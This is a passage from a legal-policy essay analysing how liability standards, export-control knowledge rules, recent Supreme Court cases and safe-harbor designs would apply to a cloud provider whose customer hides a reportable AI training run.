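- with monitoring, 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring

Monitoring prevents two frauds, but it increases the company's expected penalties by half. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the company still expects to pay less if it doesn't monitor. If F is $20 million, the company expects to pay $20 million without monitoring and $30 million with it. If F is $40 million, it expects to pay $40 million without monitoring and $60 million with it.

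This result depends on the numbers. If monitoring had left only one fraud, the company's expected penalties would have fallen to half of F, and strict liability would have encouraged monitoring as long as it cost less than the half of F it saved. Arlen and Kraakman argue that strict liability can either encourage or discourage monitoring, and that when it discourages monitoring, lawmakers can't correct this just by raising the penalty.

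Similarly, in the early years of the internet, courts deciding whether an online service was liable for its users' posts gave great weight to whether it edited content. Spier and Van Loo consider this a mistake, because a service could then defend itself by pointing out that it had taken no precautions. They want courts to ask what the service could have prevented. Hamdani and Klement find a related problem in professional firms, such as accounting firms, where harsh penalties on the whole firm might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct.

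P is in a better position than the employer in Arlen and Kraakman's example if the statute lets P correct D's failure. A company that discovers a completed fraud can't undo it by telling the government. But if P discovers D's run in its second week and reports it, the run is still going on when officials get most of the information they wanted. A statute could end P's liability at that point, which would give P a reason to look for unreported runs.

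The problem remains when P finds less definite evidence. Suppose its software flags D's work as probable training, P decides that the evidence is too weak to report, and the government later discovers the run. The software's records would help the government find P liable, while a provider without such software would have no such records. Under strict liability, P might reasonably decide not to install the software.

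A further difficulty, which Arlen and Kraakman identify, is that employees often can't see whether a company is really monitoring them. The same is true of cloud customers. Suppose P announces that it checks every large customer, and its customers believe it, so three of them hide runs instead of five. P expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of checking if it does check, but only 3 × 1/5 × F, or 0.6F, if it doesn't. P would therefore save money by announcing checks and not doing them, and customers who understood this would stop believing the announcement.

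### Separate penalties for not checking and not reporting

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is to penalize a company separately for failing to monitor, investigate and report. In their preferred arrangement, the company still pays something for each fraud the government detects, but pays much more if it has neglected these duties.

Suppose each fraud costs society $10 million and proper monitoring costs the company $4 million. With monitoring, the government detects half of the frauds, so the lower penalty has to be $20 million for the company to bear the full cost of its frauds on average. A company that monitors then expects to spend $34 million, with $4 million going to monitoring and $30 million to penalties for three frauds. A company that doesn't monitor expects to pay the higher penalty once, so it will choose to monitor if that penalty is more than $34 million.

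The higher penalty also has to give the company a reason to report the frauds it finds. If the government would eventually discover 80 percent of the frauds the company knows about, staying silent costs the company at least $27.2 million on average. The company therefore reports, because reporting costs it only $20 million.

The lower penalty is hard to justify for a cloud provider. Arlen and Kraakman include it partly to make a company bear the full cost of its business, including the harm its employees do. But D is P's customer and doesn't act on P's behalf. Also, once P has reported the run, little harm is left to pay for. If P checked properly and reported what it found, or found nothing, the theory gives little reason to penalize it for D's silence.

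A court would have to decide what counts as proper checking, and it could get this wrong. Arlen and Kraakman argue that the task is easier than it sounds, because the court only has to ask whether some further measure would have prevented more harm than it cost, not work out the ideal amount of monitoring. Reading the counters already in P's chips would often pass this test, but clamping a probe to each of 50,000 chips probably would not. Arlen and Kraakman also expect even a poorly defined duty to produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none.

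Most recent research on these questions concerns marketplaces and social media. Spier and Van Loo note that economists have only recently begun to model platform liability in earnest. In a model by Xinyu Hua and Spier, the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on how a platform charges its users. James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang model liability for online content when investigation is costly and platforms mistakenly remove lawful material and leave up unlawful material. A cloud company looking for training runs can make the same kinds of mistakes, but it knows much less about a customer's work than a social media company knows about a public post.

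*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that computing companies should have legal obligations in four roles: protecting AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against customers that break the rules. Record-keeping and verification resemble the duties that Arlen and Kraakman would enforce with separate penalties. But accepting those duties doesn't require making P liable for every report that D fails to file.

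Acting against customers carries a different risk. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, writes that regulators already require large companies to reserve a right to inspect the firms they deal with and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. He considers this a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed system would give private companies wide power without accountability. If P competes with D to build better models, a duty to cut D off would give P an excuse to stop a rival's work. If P's duty were to inform an agency instead, officials would decide whether to stop D.

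Arlen and Kraakman prefer separate penalties for poor monitoring and for not reporting when a company might fail in one duty despite its efforts. With a combined penalty, a company that expects to fail in one duty has no reason to fulfill the other. But Congress would have to set the two penalties carefully.

Suppose P is almost certain that D is hiding a run, and a proper check would cost $1 million. By not checking, P saves that $1 million and avoids having to report D, which is worth $7.2 million to P. If the government learns of the missing check only when it discovers the run, which happens one time in five, the penalty for not checking has to exceed $41 million to make P check. That is more than the $36 million needed to make P report a run it already knows about. A statute that set a lower penalty for not checking than for not reporting could therefore give P a good reason not to check.

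Inspections would allow smaller penalties, because an agency could examine P's monitoring every year without first discovering a hidden run. If the agency was sure to notice that P hadn't checked D, a penalty of slightly more than $8.2 million would be enough. Arlen and Kraakman suggest separate inspections for companies that couldn't afford the penalties for the misconduct itself. A small cloud company that couldn't pay $41 million might be able to pay $8.2 million.

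## How much must a provider know before it is at fault?

If Congress gives P its own duty to report large runs, it has to decide what P must know for a failure to report to be a violation. Congress could hold P liable regardless of what it knew, only if it meant to help D hide the run, or under a standard between those two. Commerce's 2024 proposal covered what National Law Review called "known instances" of foreign training, but "known" can mean several things.

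Congress also has to say which fact P must know to be at fault. If P has its own duty to report a run, it only needs to know that D is training a model that will pass the threshold. A law that penalized P for D's missing report should also require P to know that D hadn't filed, which P couldn't tell from its own machines. A duty on P to report is therefore easier to apply.

### Five standards, from strictest to most lenient

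Under strict liability, the provider's state of mind is irrelevant. The government would have to prove that a run on the provider's machines passed 10^26 operations and that the provider filed no report. It could establish the size of the run from the developer's training logs, without reading the provider's email.

Under a negligence standard, the cloud provider is liable if it should have known about the run. Much of the evidence would concern other providers: what checks they make on customers of the developer's size, what those checks cost, and whether they would have caught the developer.

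US export rules require "knowledge", which has a broader meaning there than in everyday speech. Under 15 CFR 772.1, as quoted in an official notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a company knows a fact if it is certain or nearly certain of it, or if it is aware of "a high probability" that the fact exists or will exist. Officials infer that awareness from evidence that the company consciously disregarded facts it knew or willfully avoided learning more. Against P, they would look for an engineer's unanswered warning or an instruction to stop looking at D's account.

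An actual knowledge standard is narrower. Someone at the provider must have known, not merely suspected, that the developer was training a reportable model. An internal message saying so would prove it.

The most lenient standard is intent to assist, under which P is liable only if it wanted to help D avoid reporting. The government might prove this with evidence that P coached D on how to describe its work, or split D's bill among several accounts so that none looked large. P would not be liable if it knew all the facts but kept quiet out of laziness.

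### What export law means by knowledge

The "high probability" test has been part of the federal law against bribing foreign officials since 1988 and of the export rules since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog. In bribery cases, prosecutors use it against companies that pay an agent abroad and avoid asking where the money goes.

In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard to the export rules' definition of knowledge and replacing the words "high probability". The change would have moved the definition toward negligence, but the old wording is still in place. That wording treats "reason to know" only as another way of saying "know". By contrast, the Treasury Department's *§ 850.216* (2024), part of a rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies, lists reason to know as a separate kind of knowledge. If Congress borrowed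 Treasury's definition for P, it could end up with a standard close to negligence that is still called knowledge.

The Supreme Court's version of willful blindness is harder to prove than knowledge under the export definition. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, describes the test from *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness and negligence aren't enough. Suppose P's engineers are nearly sure that D is training a huge model, and P keeps renting out the chips. P has knowledge under the export definition because it is aware of a high probability, but it isn't willfully blind under *Global-Tech* because it did nothing to avoid finding out more.

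The November 2026 export rule uses knowledge at the time of the transaction as its test. That test would be too narrow for a reporting law, because a provider often has little information when it signs the contract and much more a month later.

### How an ignored warning becomes knowledge

*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* is BIS's guidance on how companies should act under the knowledge standard. It relies on "red flags", which are unusual circumstances that should make a company suspect a violation. One of its examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. For a cloud company, a red flag might be a customer that rents 50,000 chips to run a chatbot that hardly anyone uses.

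A company that sees no red flags can rely on what its customer says and has no general duty to verify it. If it does see one, it must ask questions and then reassess all the information. It can proceed with the deal if there is a good explanation. If it goes ahead without one, it risks being found to have had "knowledge." BIS advises a company that still has concerns either to drop the deal or to send the agency what it knows and wait.

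An example shows why the questions matter. Suppose one in 100 of P's large customers is hiding a reportable run. P's software flags 95 percent of hidden runs and mistakenly flags 3 percent of honest customers. Because P has so many more honest customers, a flagged customer has only about a 24 percent chance of hiding a run. P then asks each flagged customer for evidence of its activity. If nine in ten honest customers can provide it but only one in ten of those hiding runs can, a customer that fails to do so has a 74 percent chance of hiding a run. The export definition sets no percentage for a high probability, but 74 percent is much easier to call high than 24 percent.

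BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists red flags about buyers of advanced chips. One is that a cloud company can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. Another may be that a customer refuses to sign a statement about its plans. The guidance also calls for extra scrutiny of data centers with at least 10 megawatts of capacity for advanced chips, because they could supply enough computing to train AI models for Chinese companies. D's chips draw 35 megawatts, but D is American and the scrutiny is for chip buyers, so P couldn't simply adopt this list to look for unreported domestic runs.

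Lawyers disagree somewhat about the effect of such guidance. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that the May 2025 documents "confer" knowledge on exporters. Hughes Hubbard, another law firm, sees them as preparation for more enforcement based on high probability. WilmerHale's claim goes too far if it means that publishing a list of warning signs proves what a company knew about one customer, because BIS states that its red-flag guidance does not change or interpret the regulations. But the guidance does make it much harder for a company that saw a listed warning sign to argue that it didn't recognize it.

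### Three versions of D and P

The table applies each standard to three versions of the case. In all three, D's run passed the threshold on P's machines and P filed nothing.

| Standard | D told P a plausible lie | P's account manager saw D's plans | P chose not to collect usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence | Liable if reasonable checks would have exposed the lie | Probably liable | Liable if collecting the data was worth the cost |
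| Knowledge under 15 CFR 772.1 | Not liable, unless P ignored red flags | Probably liable | Liable only if P already thought a reportable run highly likely |
| Actual knowledge | Not liable | Depends on what the manager understood, and whether it counts as P's knowledge | Not liable, unless willful blindness counts as knowledge |
| Intent to assist | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

Suppose D says it is running a chatbot for a large retailer, and the retailer exists and has millions of customers. P has no reason to doubt this when it signs. Three weeks later, P's network data show that all 50,000 chips regularly exchange data with each other and send almost nothing to the internet. If an engineer notices, P has a red flag and has to ask D about it. If nobody looks, P still has no knowledge under the export definition, but a court might find it negligent, because P already collects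 much of this data and it seems reasonable to expect P to check a $144 million account once.

The account manager's case depends on what the plans contained. Suppose the manager saw a slide that described a "frontier model" and gave its number of weights and the amount of training data. Those two figures are enough to estimate the size of the run, but a salesperson probably wouldn't multiply them. The manager might therefore have actual knowledge that D was training a model, but not that the run was reportable. Under the export definition, though, the words "frontier model" and a contract for 50,000 chips might together make the manager aware of a high probability that it was reportable.

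It is then unclear whether P knows what its account manager knows. Export Law Blog discussed this problem in the case of Amplifier Research, a company the government had charged with "acting with knowledge" of illegal exports. The definition of knowledge, the blog pointed out, leaves open when a company knows something and whether every employee's knowledge counts. BIS tells companies that an employee's knowledge can count, and that failing to set up a way for senior officials to evaluate what employees learn could be a form of self-blinding. That rule is sensible for P, because otherwise a provider could protect itself by keeping its sales staff from talking to its lawyers.

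In the last version, it matters why P lacks the data. If P has never collected detailed readings from any customer's chips, because customers value their privacy and storage costs money, it doesn't know about D's run under the export definition. But if P's engineers become suspicious and a manager tells them to switch off the readings for D's account, that is willful avoidance, and it would probably satisfy even the stricter test in *Global-Tech*. Whether the missing data could be evidence of knowledge therefore depends on what P suspected when it decided not to collect it.

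### Knowing a customer and monitoring its work

A duty to know the customer does not by itself require a cloud provider to monitor what the customer does. The provider can check a developer's identity and ownership before the developer starts using its machines. Monitoring happens afterward, and it requires different tools and staff and some intrusion into the developer's work.

The export guidance takes a position between the two. It tells companies not to cut off information that reaches them "in the normal course of business", for example by instructing the sales force to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product, but it doesn't tell them to create new sources of information. Under this guidance, P may not throw away readings because they might be inconvenient, but it doesn't have to install a new sensor.

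One red flag applied more directly to AI training. It covered cloud companies helping certain foreign customers train models whose weights fell under export classification 4E091. BIS wanted those companies to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to either apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. Even here, BIS didn't ask them to monitor the training run. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the 4E091 classification, so the red flag no longer covers any models.

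Copyright law separates the two duties explicitly. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) protects online services from liability for users' copying if they meet certain conditions, which don't include monitoring users or looking for violations. A service can't claim some of these protections if it knows facts that make a violation obvious. Ochoa explains that courts have read this to mean facts about *specific* violations, because otherwise a service that knew only that some users were copying would have to search for the details. If Congress wants P to monitor large customers, it should say so and not rely on courts to find that duty in the words "know your customer".

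### Taamneh and Cox

If the statute required only the developer to report, the government might still accuse the provider of helping the developer break it. Two recent Supreme Court decisions suggest that this accusation would usually fail.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after a member of ISIS killed Nawras Alassaf in an attack on a nightclub in Turkey. His family sued social media companies under a law that makes people liable if they aid and abet an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that the companies had done too little to remove ISIS from their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court read "aids and abets" to mean "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong.

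The platforms' algorithms had matched ISIS content with interested users, but the Court considered this passive assistance. It was reluctant to impose liability for "mere passive nonfeasance", or failing to act (quoted in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*). To show that the companies' inaction was culpable, the family would have needed strong evidence of both assistance and a guilty state of mind. The Court also thought internet and phone companies are not culpable merely for serving the public at large (quoted in News/Media Alliance's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion but called the decision "narrow in important respects" (quoted by the law firm Akerman).

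Cox, the internet provider sued in *Cox v. Sony* (decided on March 25, 2026), knew more about individual customers. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy of warnings and suspensions. Ochoa reports that in those years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable, partly because it had kept serving known infringers to avoid losing revenue.

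All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that an internet provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. The record companies could prove this only by showing that Cox had encouraged infringement or that its service had no substantial lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, and most people use the internet lawfully. Knowing that particular subscribers would probably infringe again was not enough to make Cox liable, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains.

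Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but would have left room for liability for ordinary aiding and abetting. In her view, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge, if the defendant is substantially certain of what will follow and goes ahead anyway. But the notices Cox received identified only an internet connection, so the infringer might have been anyone in a household, a university residence or a hospital, or a customer of a smaller internet company that bought its service from Cox.

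P differs from Cox in ways that would matter to Sotomayor. It has negotiated a large contract with one company, and if it knows about the run, it knows who is responsible. A provider that sells to a reseller would be closer to Cox's position. Ochoa criticizes the majority for ignoring a similar point when it relied on an earlier case about video recorders. The manufacturer in that case had nothing more to do with buyers after the sale, while a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers that it can end.

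Even so, P would be hard to describe as D's accomplice. Its chips help D train a model, which is legal, and they don't help D avoid filing a form. P might be an accomplice if it invented a cover story for D, but keeping the machines running looks like the kind of conduct the Court excused in both cases.

Copyright law also recognizes vicarious liability, which doesn't depend on knowledge. It applies to someone who profits directly from a violation and has the right and ability to supervise the violator. The appeals court found that Cox did not profit directly, because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. The Supreme Court did not review that finding. D likewise pays P $144 million whether or not it files a report. The argument against P would be stronger if P owned a fifth of D and gained from the secrecy.

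### A duty of the provider's own

Congress could still require P to report. In *Taamneh* and *Cox*, the Court decided when one party is liable for another's wrong. If a statute requires P to file a report and P doesn't, the wrong is P's own, and a court need not ask whether P encouraged D or took part in its violation. Similarly, a bank that fails to report a cash deposit can't defend itself by proving that it didn't help the depositor.

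The reasoning in *Cox* supports letting a statute set the knowledge standard. Justice Thomas wrote that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's conduct, it ordinarily says so expressly, and the Copyright Act doesn't. The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress could amend that act to define the required knowledge. *Taamneh* also leaves room for such a statute, because the Court objected to punishing inaction under an aiding-and-abetting law, whereas a reporting statute would make the inaction itself illegal.

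Statutes on the same subject can produce different results if their wording differs. Transnational Litigation Blog contrasts *Taamneh* with a 2010 case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Court broadly interpreted a ban on "material support" for terrorist groups. Under that ban, providing the support is the offense, and a person who knows what the group is can be guilty without wanting to further its attacks.

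But a statute that only offered P protection in return for reporting would probably not work, because P would have little reason to earn protection from a liability it didn't face. The DMCA offers internet providers this kind of conditional protection, and the record companies argued that the protection would be pointless if providers had no liability to begin with. The Court replied that the DMCA creates only defenses, so failing to qualify for one doesn't make anyone liable. Sotomayor worried that providers now have little reason to meet the DMCA's conditions.

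### Refusing customers or refusing to look

Strict liability gives P a reason to turn away customers it can't be sure about. Suppose the penalty for a hidden run is $288 million and the government discovers one in five. Each customer that hides a run then costs P an average of $57.6 million in penalties. P earns $14.4 million from a contract of D's size, so it would turn away any customer it thought had more than a 25 percent chance of hiding a run. Among customers just above that threshold, about three in four would be innocent. P could keep these customers and file reports on them instead, but only if the law accepted reports based on suspicion.

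Groups that defend online speech have made the same argument about platforms. In *Taamneh*, the Knight First Amendment Institute supported a brief that warned that broad liability would make platforms remove lawful posts and asked the Court to require actual knowledge of specific material. Ochoa considers losing internet access a disproportionate penalty for alleged copying. The concern carries less weight when the provider only has to file a report, because D can keep training after P reports it to the government, unlike a household whose internet connection is cut off.

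An actual-knowledge standard has the opposite problem, since it discourages P from checking. P must report any run it discovers, and may lose business as a result, but it does nothing wrong if it never checks. So customers with something to hide will prefer a provider that ignores its own meters. The intent standard is even more lenient, but it gives P less reason to avoid checking, because P could learn everything about D's run and legally say nothing.

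Under the export definition, P isn't liable if a convincing lie fools it, and it can't escape liability by choosing not to look further once it suspects something. But it can still avoid liability by never setting up a system that might make it suspicious. A negligence standard would cover that case, but P would have to guess what a court will later consider reasonable.

Congress could address this by setting different standards for different failures. It could list the readings, such as chip-hours, activity counters and network traffic, that providers must keep for very large customers, and make providers strictly liable for failing to keep them. P would know exactly what to do, and an inspector could check compliance without knowing anything about D. Congress could make providers liable for failing to report a run only if they had knowledge, as the export rules define it. P would receive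 the required readings in the normal course of business, so ignoring what they showed could count as conscious disregard.

P still wouldn't be aware of a pattern in this data unless somebody there examined it. Congress could require a review whenever one customer had used, say, 36 million chip-hours in 60 days. D would reach that level on day 30. If the counters showed steady training at 40 percent utilization, D would have performed about 5.2 × 10^25 operations by then and would be on course to pass the reporting threshold on day 58. The export definition of knowledge includes awareness that something will probably happen, so P could have knowledge of a reportable run four weeks before it became reportable.

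## What should a good-faith safe harbor protect?

Even if Congress made P liable only for runs it knew about, P would want to know in advance what it must do to stay out of trouble. An agency can always argue later that some odd payment or network reading should have made P suspicious. A safe harbor avoids that argument by listing conditions and protecting any provider that meets them. But the term can refer to three protections:

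- Reliance protection covers a provider that believed a customer's false statement. If D said it was running a chatbot and P had no reason to doubt it, the government can't penalize P for the missing report.
- Program protection covers a provider that ran an adequate monitoring program, even though the program missed D's run.
- Disclosure protection covers a provider that gave the government information about its customer. It stops D from suing P for doing so.

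P might need more than one of these protections for the same run. Suppose P believes D's statement for a month, then learns it was false and reports D. Reliance protection would cover the month in which P filed nothing, but D could still sue over the report unless P also had disclosure protection. American banks have versions of all three.

### Believing the customer

31 CFR 1010.230, a Treasury Department rule, requires a bank to find out which people own or control a company that becomes its customer. The company names each individual who owns at least 25 percent of it and one person who runs it. The bank must verify their identities, for instance by checking their passports, but it can take the company's word that they are the owners. It loses this protection if it knows facts that would reasonably call the information into question. For example, if the company names its receptionist as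 the sole owner, but someone else has told the banker that he owns it, the bank can no longer rely on the company's answer.

This rule suits banks because they often have no other way to learn who owns a private company. P is in a similar position when D describes its plans or its work on other companies' machines. But P has its own records of how many chip-hours D used, so it shouldn't be able to rely on D's word for that. If the bank rule were copied exactly, a provider that collected readings and never looked at them might stay protected, because a bank loses protection only if it *knows* facts that contradict what its customer told it.

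### Relying on a program

Another Treasury rule, 31 CFR 1020.220, requires banks to have a written program for identifying customers. The procedures must allow the bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. So a bank that follows a sound program but is fooled by an excellent forgery has not necessarily broken the rule.

A similar rule for training runs would protect P if it used a reasonable method of spotting hidden runs and actually applied it to D. If P's software catches 95 percent of hidden runs but misses D's, the rule would still protect P. It shouldn't protect P if P's managers exempted D from the checks because P owned a fifth of D.

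Providers would also need to know what counts as adequate. BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, complained that Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal left unclear which controls would qualify a provider for its abuse-deterrence exemption, how long Commerce could take to decide and how a provider could appeal. BSA suggested letting providers qualify without a formal application if they met set standards, such as ISO cybersecurity certifications. That might work for the identity checks the exemption covered, but not for training reports, because an auditor can certify P's cybersecurity without looking at what D is doing with 50,000 chips.

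The bank rule also lets one bank rely on another financial institution's identity checks, on three conditions:

- the reliance is reasonable in the circumstances
- the other institution must itself have an anti-money-laundering program and answers to a federal financial regulator
- the other institution signs a contract to certify every year that it has its program in place and will carry out the checks

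When the agencies issued the rule in 2003, they explained that a bank meeting these conditions would not be responsible if the other institution did the checks badly. The same approach could help a cloud company that sells through resellers.

### Protection for telling the government

Banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department. Under 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), a customer can't sue the bank or its employees for making a report, whether under federal law, state law or a contract. The protection covers voluntary reports as well as required ones, and the bank's failure to tell the customer about the report.

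The government can still bring its own case against the bank. A bank that helped a customer launder money for two years can't escape prosecution by finally reporting the customer. Under an equivalent rule for cloud companies, if P learned of D's run in week two and reported it in week eight, D couldn't sue P, but the agency could still penalize P for the six-week delay.

Courts have disagreed about whether a bank must act in good faith to get this protection. A federal appeals court in Atlanta required a good-faith suspicion (*Lopez v. First Union*, 1997), but one in New York found no such requirement in the statute (*Lee v. Bankers Trust*, 1999). Congress should require good faith from cloud companies, since P may be competing with D to build better models. If P were immune even for reports it knew to be false, it could use them to harass D.

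Banks are also forbidden to tell a customer about a suspicious-activity report. Secrecy makes sense when a warned customer could move the money within minutes. It would work poorly for training runs, because P will often have to question D to find out whether there is anything to report, and D can't erase P's record of the chip-hours.

### Why P can't simply report its customer

Cloud companies need disclosure protection partly because of the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy statute. Unless an exception applies, Section 2702 of Title 18 bars companies that offer communications, storage or computer processing to the public from giving the government a customer's records or the contents of its communications. The Act probably covers P, and D could sue P for damages if P knowingly violated it.

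BSA argued that Commerce's 2024 proposal would have forced providers to break this law. The government normally needs a subpoena to get identifying details about a customer. BSA thought officials would need a court order to get the description of the run, or a warrant if the description revealed the contents of communications. The proposal would have required providers to send all of this without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

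BSA's argument is strong for the customer's records. It is weaker for contents, at least when it comes to the number of operations, because P can calculate that number from its own bills without reading anything D sent. Copying D's training settings into the report would be much closer to disclosing contents.

Few of the Act's exceptions would help P. One covers emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, and another lets a provider protect its own rights or property, but neither applies when the only problem is a missing report on a lawful training run. The consent exception is more promising, because P could have every large customer agree in its contract that P may send specified records to the agency. But P would have to renegotiate existing contracts, and a customer might later dispute how much it had agreed to.

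Oddly, the Act lets a provider give non-content records to anyone outside the government. It would let P tell a rival cloud company, but not Commerce, how many chip-hours D had used.

Commerce could not repeal the Stored Communications Act by issuing a rule, so it needed to answer BSA's objection. Congress would have an easier time, because it could require the cloud provider to report the developer and add an exception to the Act in the same law. It has already done this for child sexual abuse material. Online services must report any they learn of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Act has an exception for those reports.

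BSA also suggested a way to avoid most of the conflict. Foreign customers using a very large amount of computing power would notify the government themselves, and the provider would only check that they had done so. The notice would cover only the amount of computing. This could work for American customers too, and P would not have to vouch for facts that only D knows. But a customer running a huge chatbot would also have to file, since the duty would apply whatever the computing was for. If Congress limited the duty to training, D could avoid it by telling P that it wasn't training anything, and P would again have to decide whether to believe D.

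### The Cloud Security Act

On June 30, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 9546, the *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would create an exception allowing cloud companies to voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse of their services by foreign customers associated with US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). It went to the House Judiciary Committee.

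Gottheimer also drafted an amendment to the annual defense bill that would change the same sections of the Stored Communications Act. A provider could use the new exception only if it believed in good faith that the exception applied, and could disclose only what was necessary. The exception would cover only customers associated with "specified foreign entities", the tax-code category that Gottheimer had used in his January draft.

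The limit on what P may disclose is sensible. If P suspected that a Shanghai laboratory was misusing its service, Commerce might need the laboratory's name, its payment records and the number of chip-hours it used, but would rarely need a copy of the training data. The good-faith condition would make it riskier for P to invent suspicions about a competitor.

The two sponsors have described the bill differently. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said it would "require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying users' identities. Gottheimer's office described reporting as voluntary, and the bill's official title mentions only "exceptions for notifications". The amendment does not require identity checks. Gottheimer's January draft required providers to check identities and notify the government,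 but it offered them no safe harbor and left the Stored Communications Act unchanged.

The amendment would allow P to report the Shanghai laboratory but would not require it to. If another statute required P to report the run, the amendment would not excuse P's silence. The amendment also contains no reliance protection, so it would not help P if the laboratory had deceived P.

The amendment would not help P in D's case, because D is an ordinary American developer. An American company might count as a specified foreign entity if, for example, Chinese owners controlled it, but D would not. P could tell the Commerce Department about a Chinese customer misusing a few rented chips, but the Stored Communications Act would still restrict what P could tell the department about D's 50,000 chips.

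The amendment also ties disclosures to export-control rules, which may limit its use even for Chinese customers. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) noted that, as of January 2026, Commerce did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. If a provider could disclose only suspected export violations, it might have had little to disclose. The export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 gives data centers abroad more to report, but it does not seem to cover rentals of chips in the United States.

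The amendment appears never to have reached a vote. The House Rules Committee limited debate to amendments printed in its report. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists five of them under Gottheimer's name, and none concerns cloud computing. The House passed the defense bill in July (House Republicans, 2026). The exception could still become law if negotiators added it to the final defense bill or Congress passed H.R. 9546 separately.

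Representative Angie Craig also proposed "reporting requirements" for communications and remote computing companies, for certain drug offenses, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). A law on unreported training runs could impose a similar duty, but it would need its own exception to the Stored Communications Act that covers American developers as well as foreign ones.

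### Drafting a reliance safe harbor

Reliance protection would be very valuable to P under strict liability. Under the export rules' knowledge standard, P would usually have a defense if it had been convincingly lied to, so the protection would mainly give it certainty. P could show that it had completed the listed steps instead of arguing about what its engineers believed.

A workable safe harbor might have five conditions:

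- Signed statement. Before D gets more than 5,000 chips, one of its officers signs a statement of what they are for and how many operations D's largest training run will take, including work on other companies' machines and its own. D agrees to correct the statement within five days if its plans change.
- Identity check. P confirms that D exists, who owns it and that the officer has authority to sign, using contact details P found independently.
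- Usage check. P compares the statement with its billing records, chip counters and network traffic once D has used 36 million chip-hours within 60 days. It checks again when D's operations on its machines reach the total D gave or the reporting threshold, whichever comes first.
- Records. P keeps the statement and the results of its checks for five years.
- Prompt report. If P finds a contradiction, it asks D to explain. Unless D resolves the matter within five days, P tells the agency what it found.

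If P can prove that it met all five conditions, the government can't penalize it for the missing report. P gets no protection if it knew the statement was false or was willfully blind to its falsity. The last condition also requires legal protection for P's disclosures, since P shouldn't have to risk a lawsuit from D to keep its protection against the government.

The officer should address the statement to the agency as well as to P. Under the 2024 proposal, Commerce might have had trouble punishing a developer whose lie kept its provider from filing anything. If D also makes the false statement to the agency, it has lied to the government whether or not P has violated the law.

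The 5,000-chip limit would exempt most customers, and a customer that small would need more than a year and a half to reach the threshold at D's speeds.

BSA wanted customers to be able to use their accounts while providers verified their identities, because customers might otherwise turn to foreign companies. The bank rule similarly lets a bank's procedures set terms for transactions during verification. P could let D start with 1,000 chips while verifying D's identity. In a week, those chips would perform only about 0.24 percent of the operations needed to reach the threshold.

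BSA also asked Commerce to shorten the period for keeping identity records from two years to 90 days after an account closes, partly because stored customer data attracts hackers. Ninety days would be too short here, because D might not release its model until a year after training and the government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. By then P would have deleted the evidence that it had been careful.

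P could reduce the security risk by keeping summaries and deleting most of the detailed readings after its checks. Nine readings per chip every second would produce about 2.3 trillion numbers over 60 days, while one daily total for each of D's chips would produce 3 million.

### Four test cases

Suppose D plans to train a model with one trillion weights on 16 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, so D truthfully signs a statement that it will stay below the threshold. A storage failure then forces D to repeat several days of work, and its engineers forget to count the repeated work. On day 30, P counts 5.2 × 10^25 operations and sees nothing wrong. On day 56, the count passes D's stated total, so P asks D why. D finds its mistake, realizes that the run will pass the threshold on day 58, and files a report. The safe harbor protects P, and D bears any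 penalty for filing late.

In the next case, somebody rents the chips in the name of a real retailer and forges an officer's signature. Calling the number printed on the forged document isn't an adequate identity check, because an accomplice may answer. If P finds the retailer's number independently and calls it, the retailer will probably say it has never heard of the contract. A corrupt employee there might still confirm the contract, but P would then have acted reasonably and would be protected for the time being. If network data later show that all 50,000 chips are working on one model and exchange almost no data with the retailer's customers, P has to ask for an explanation.

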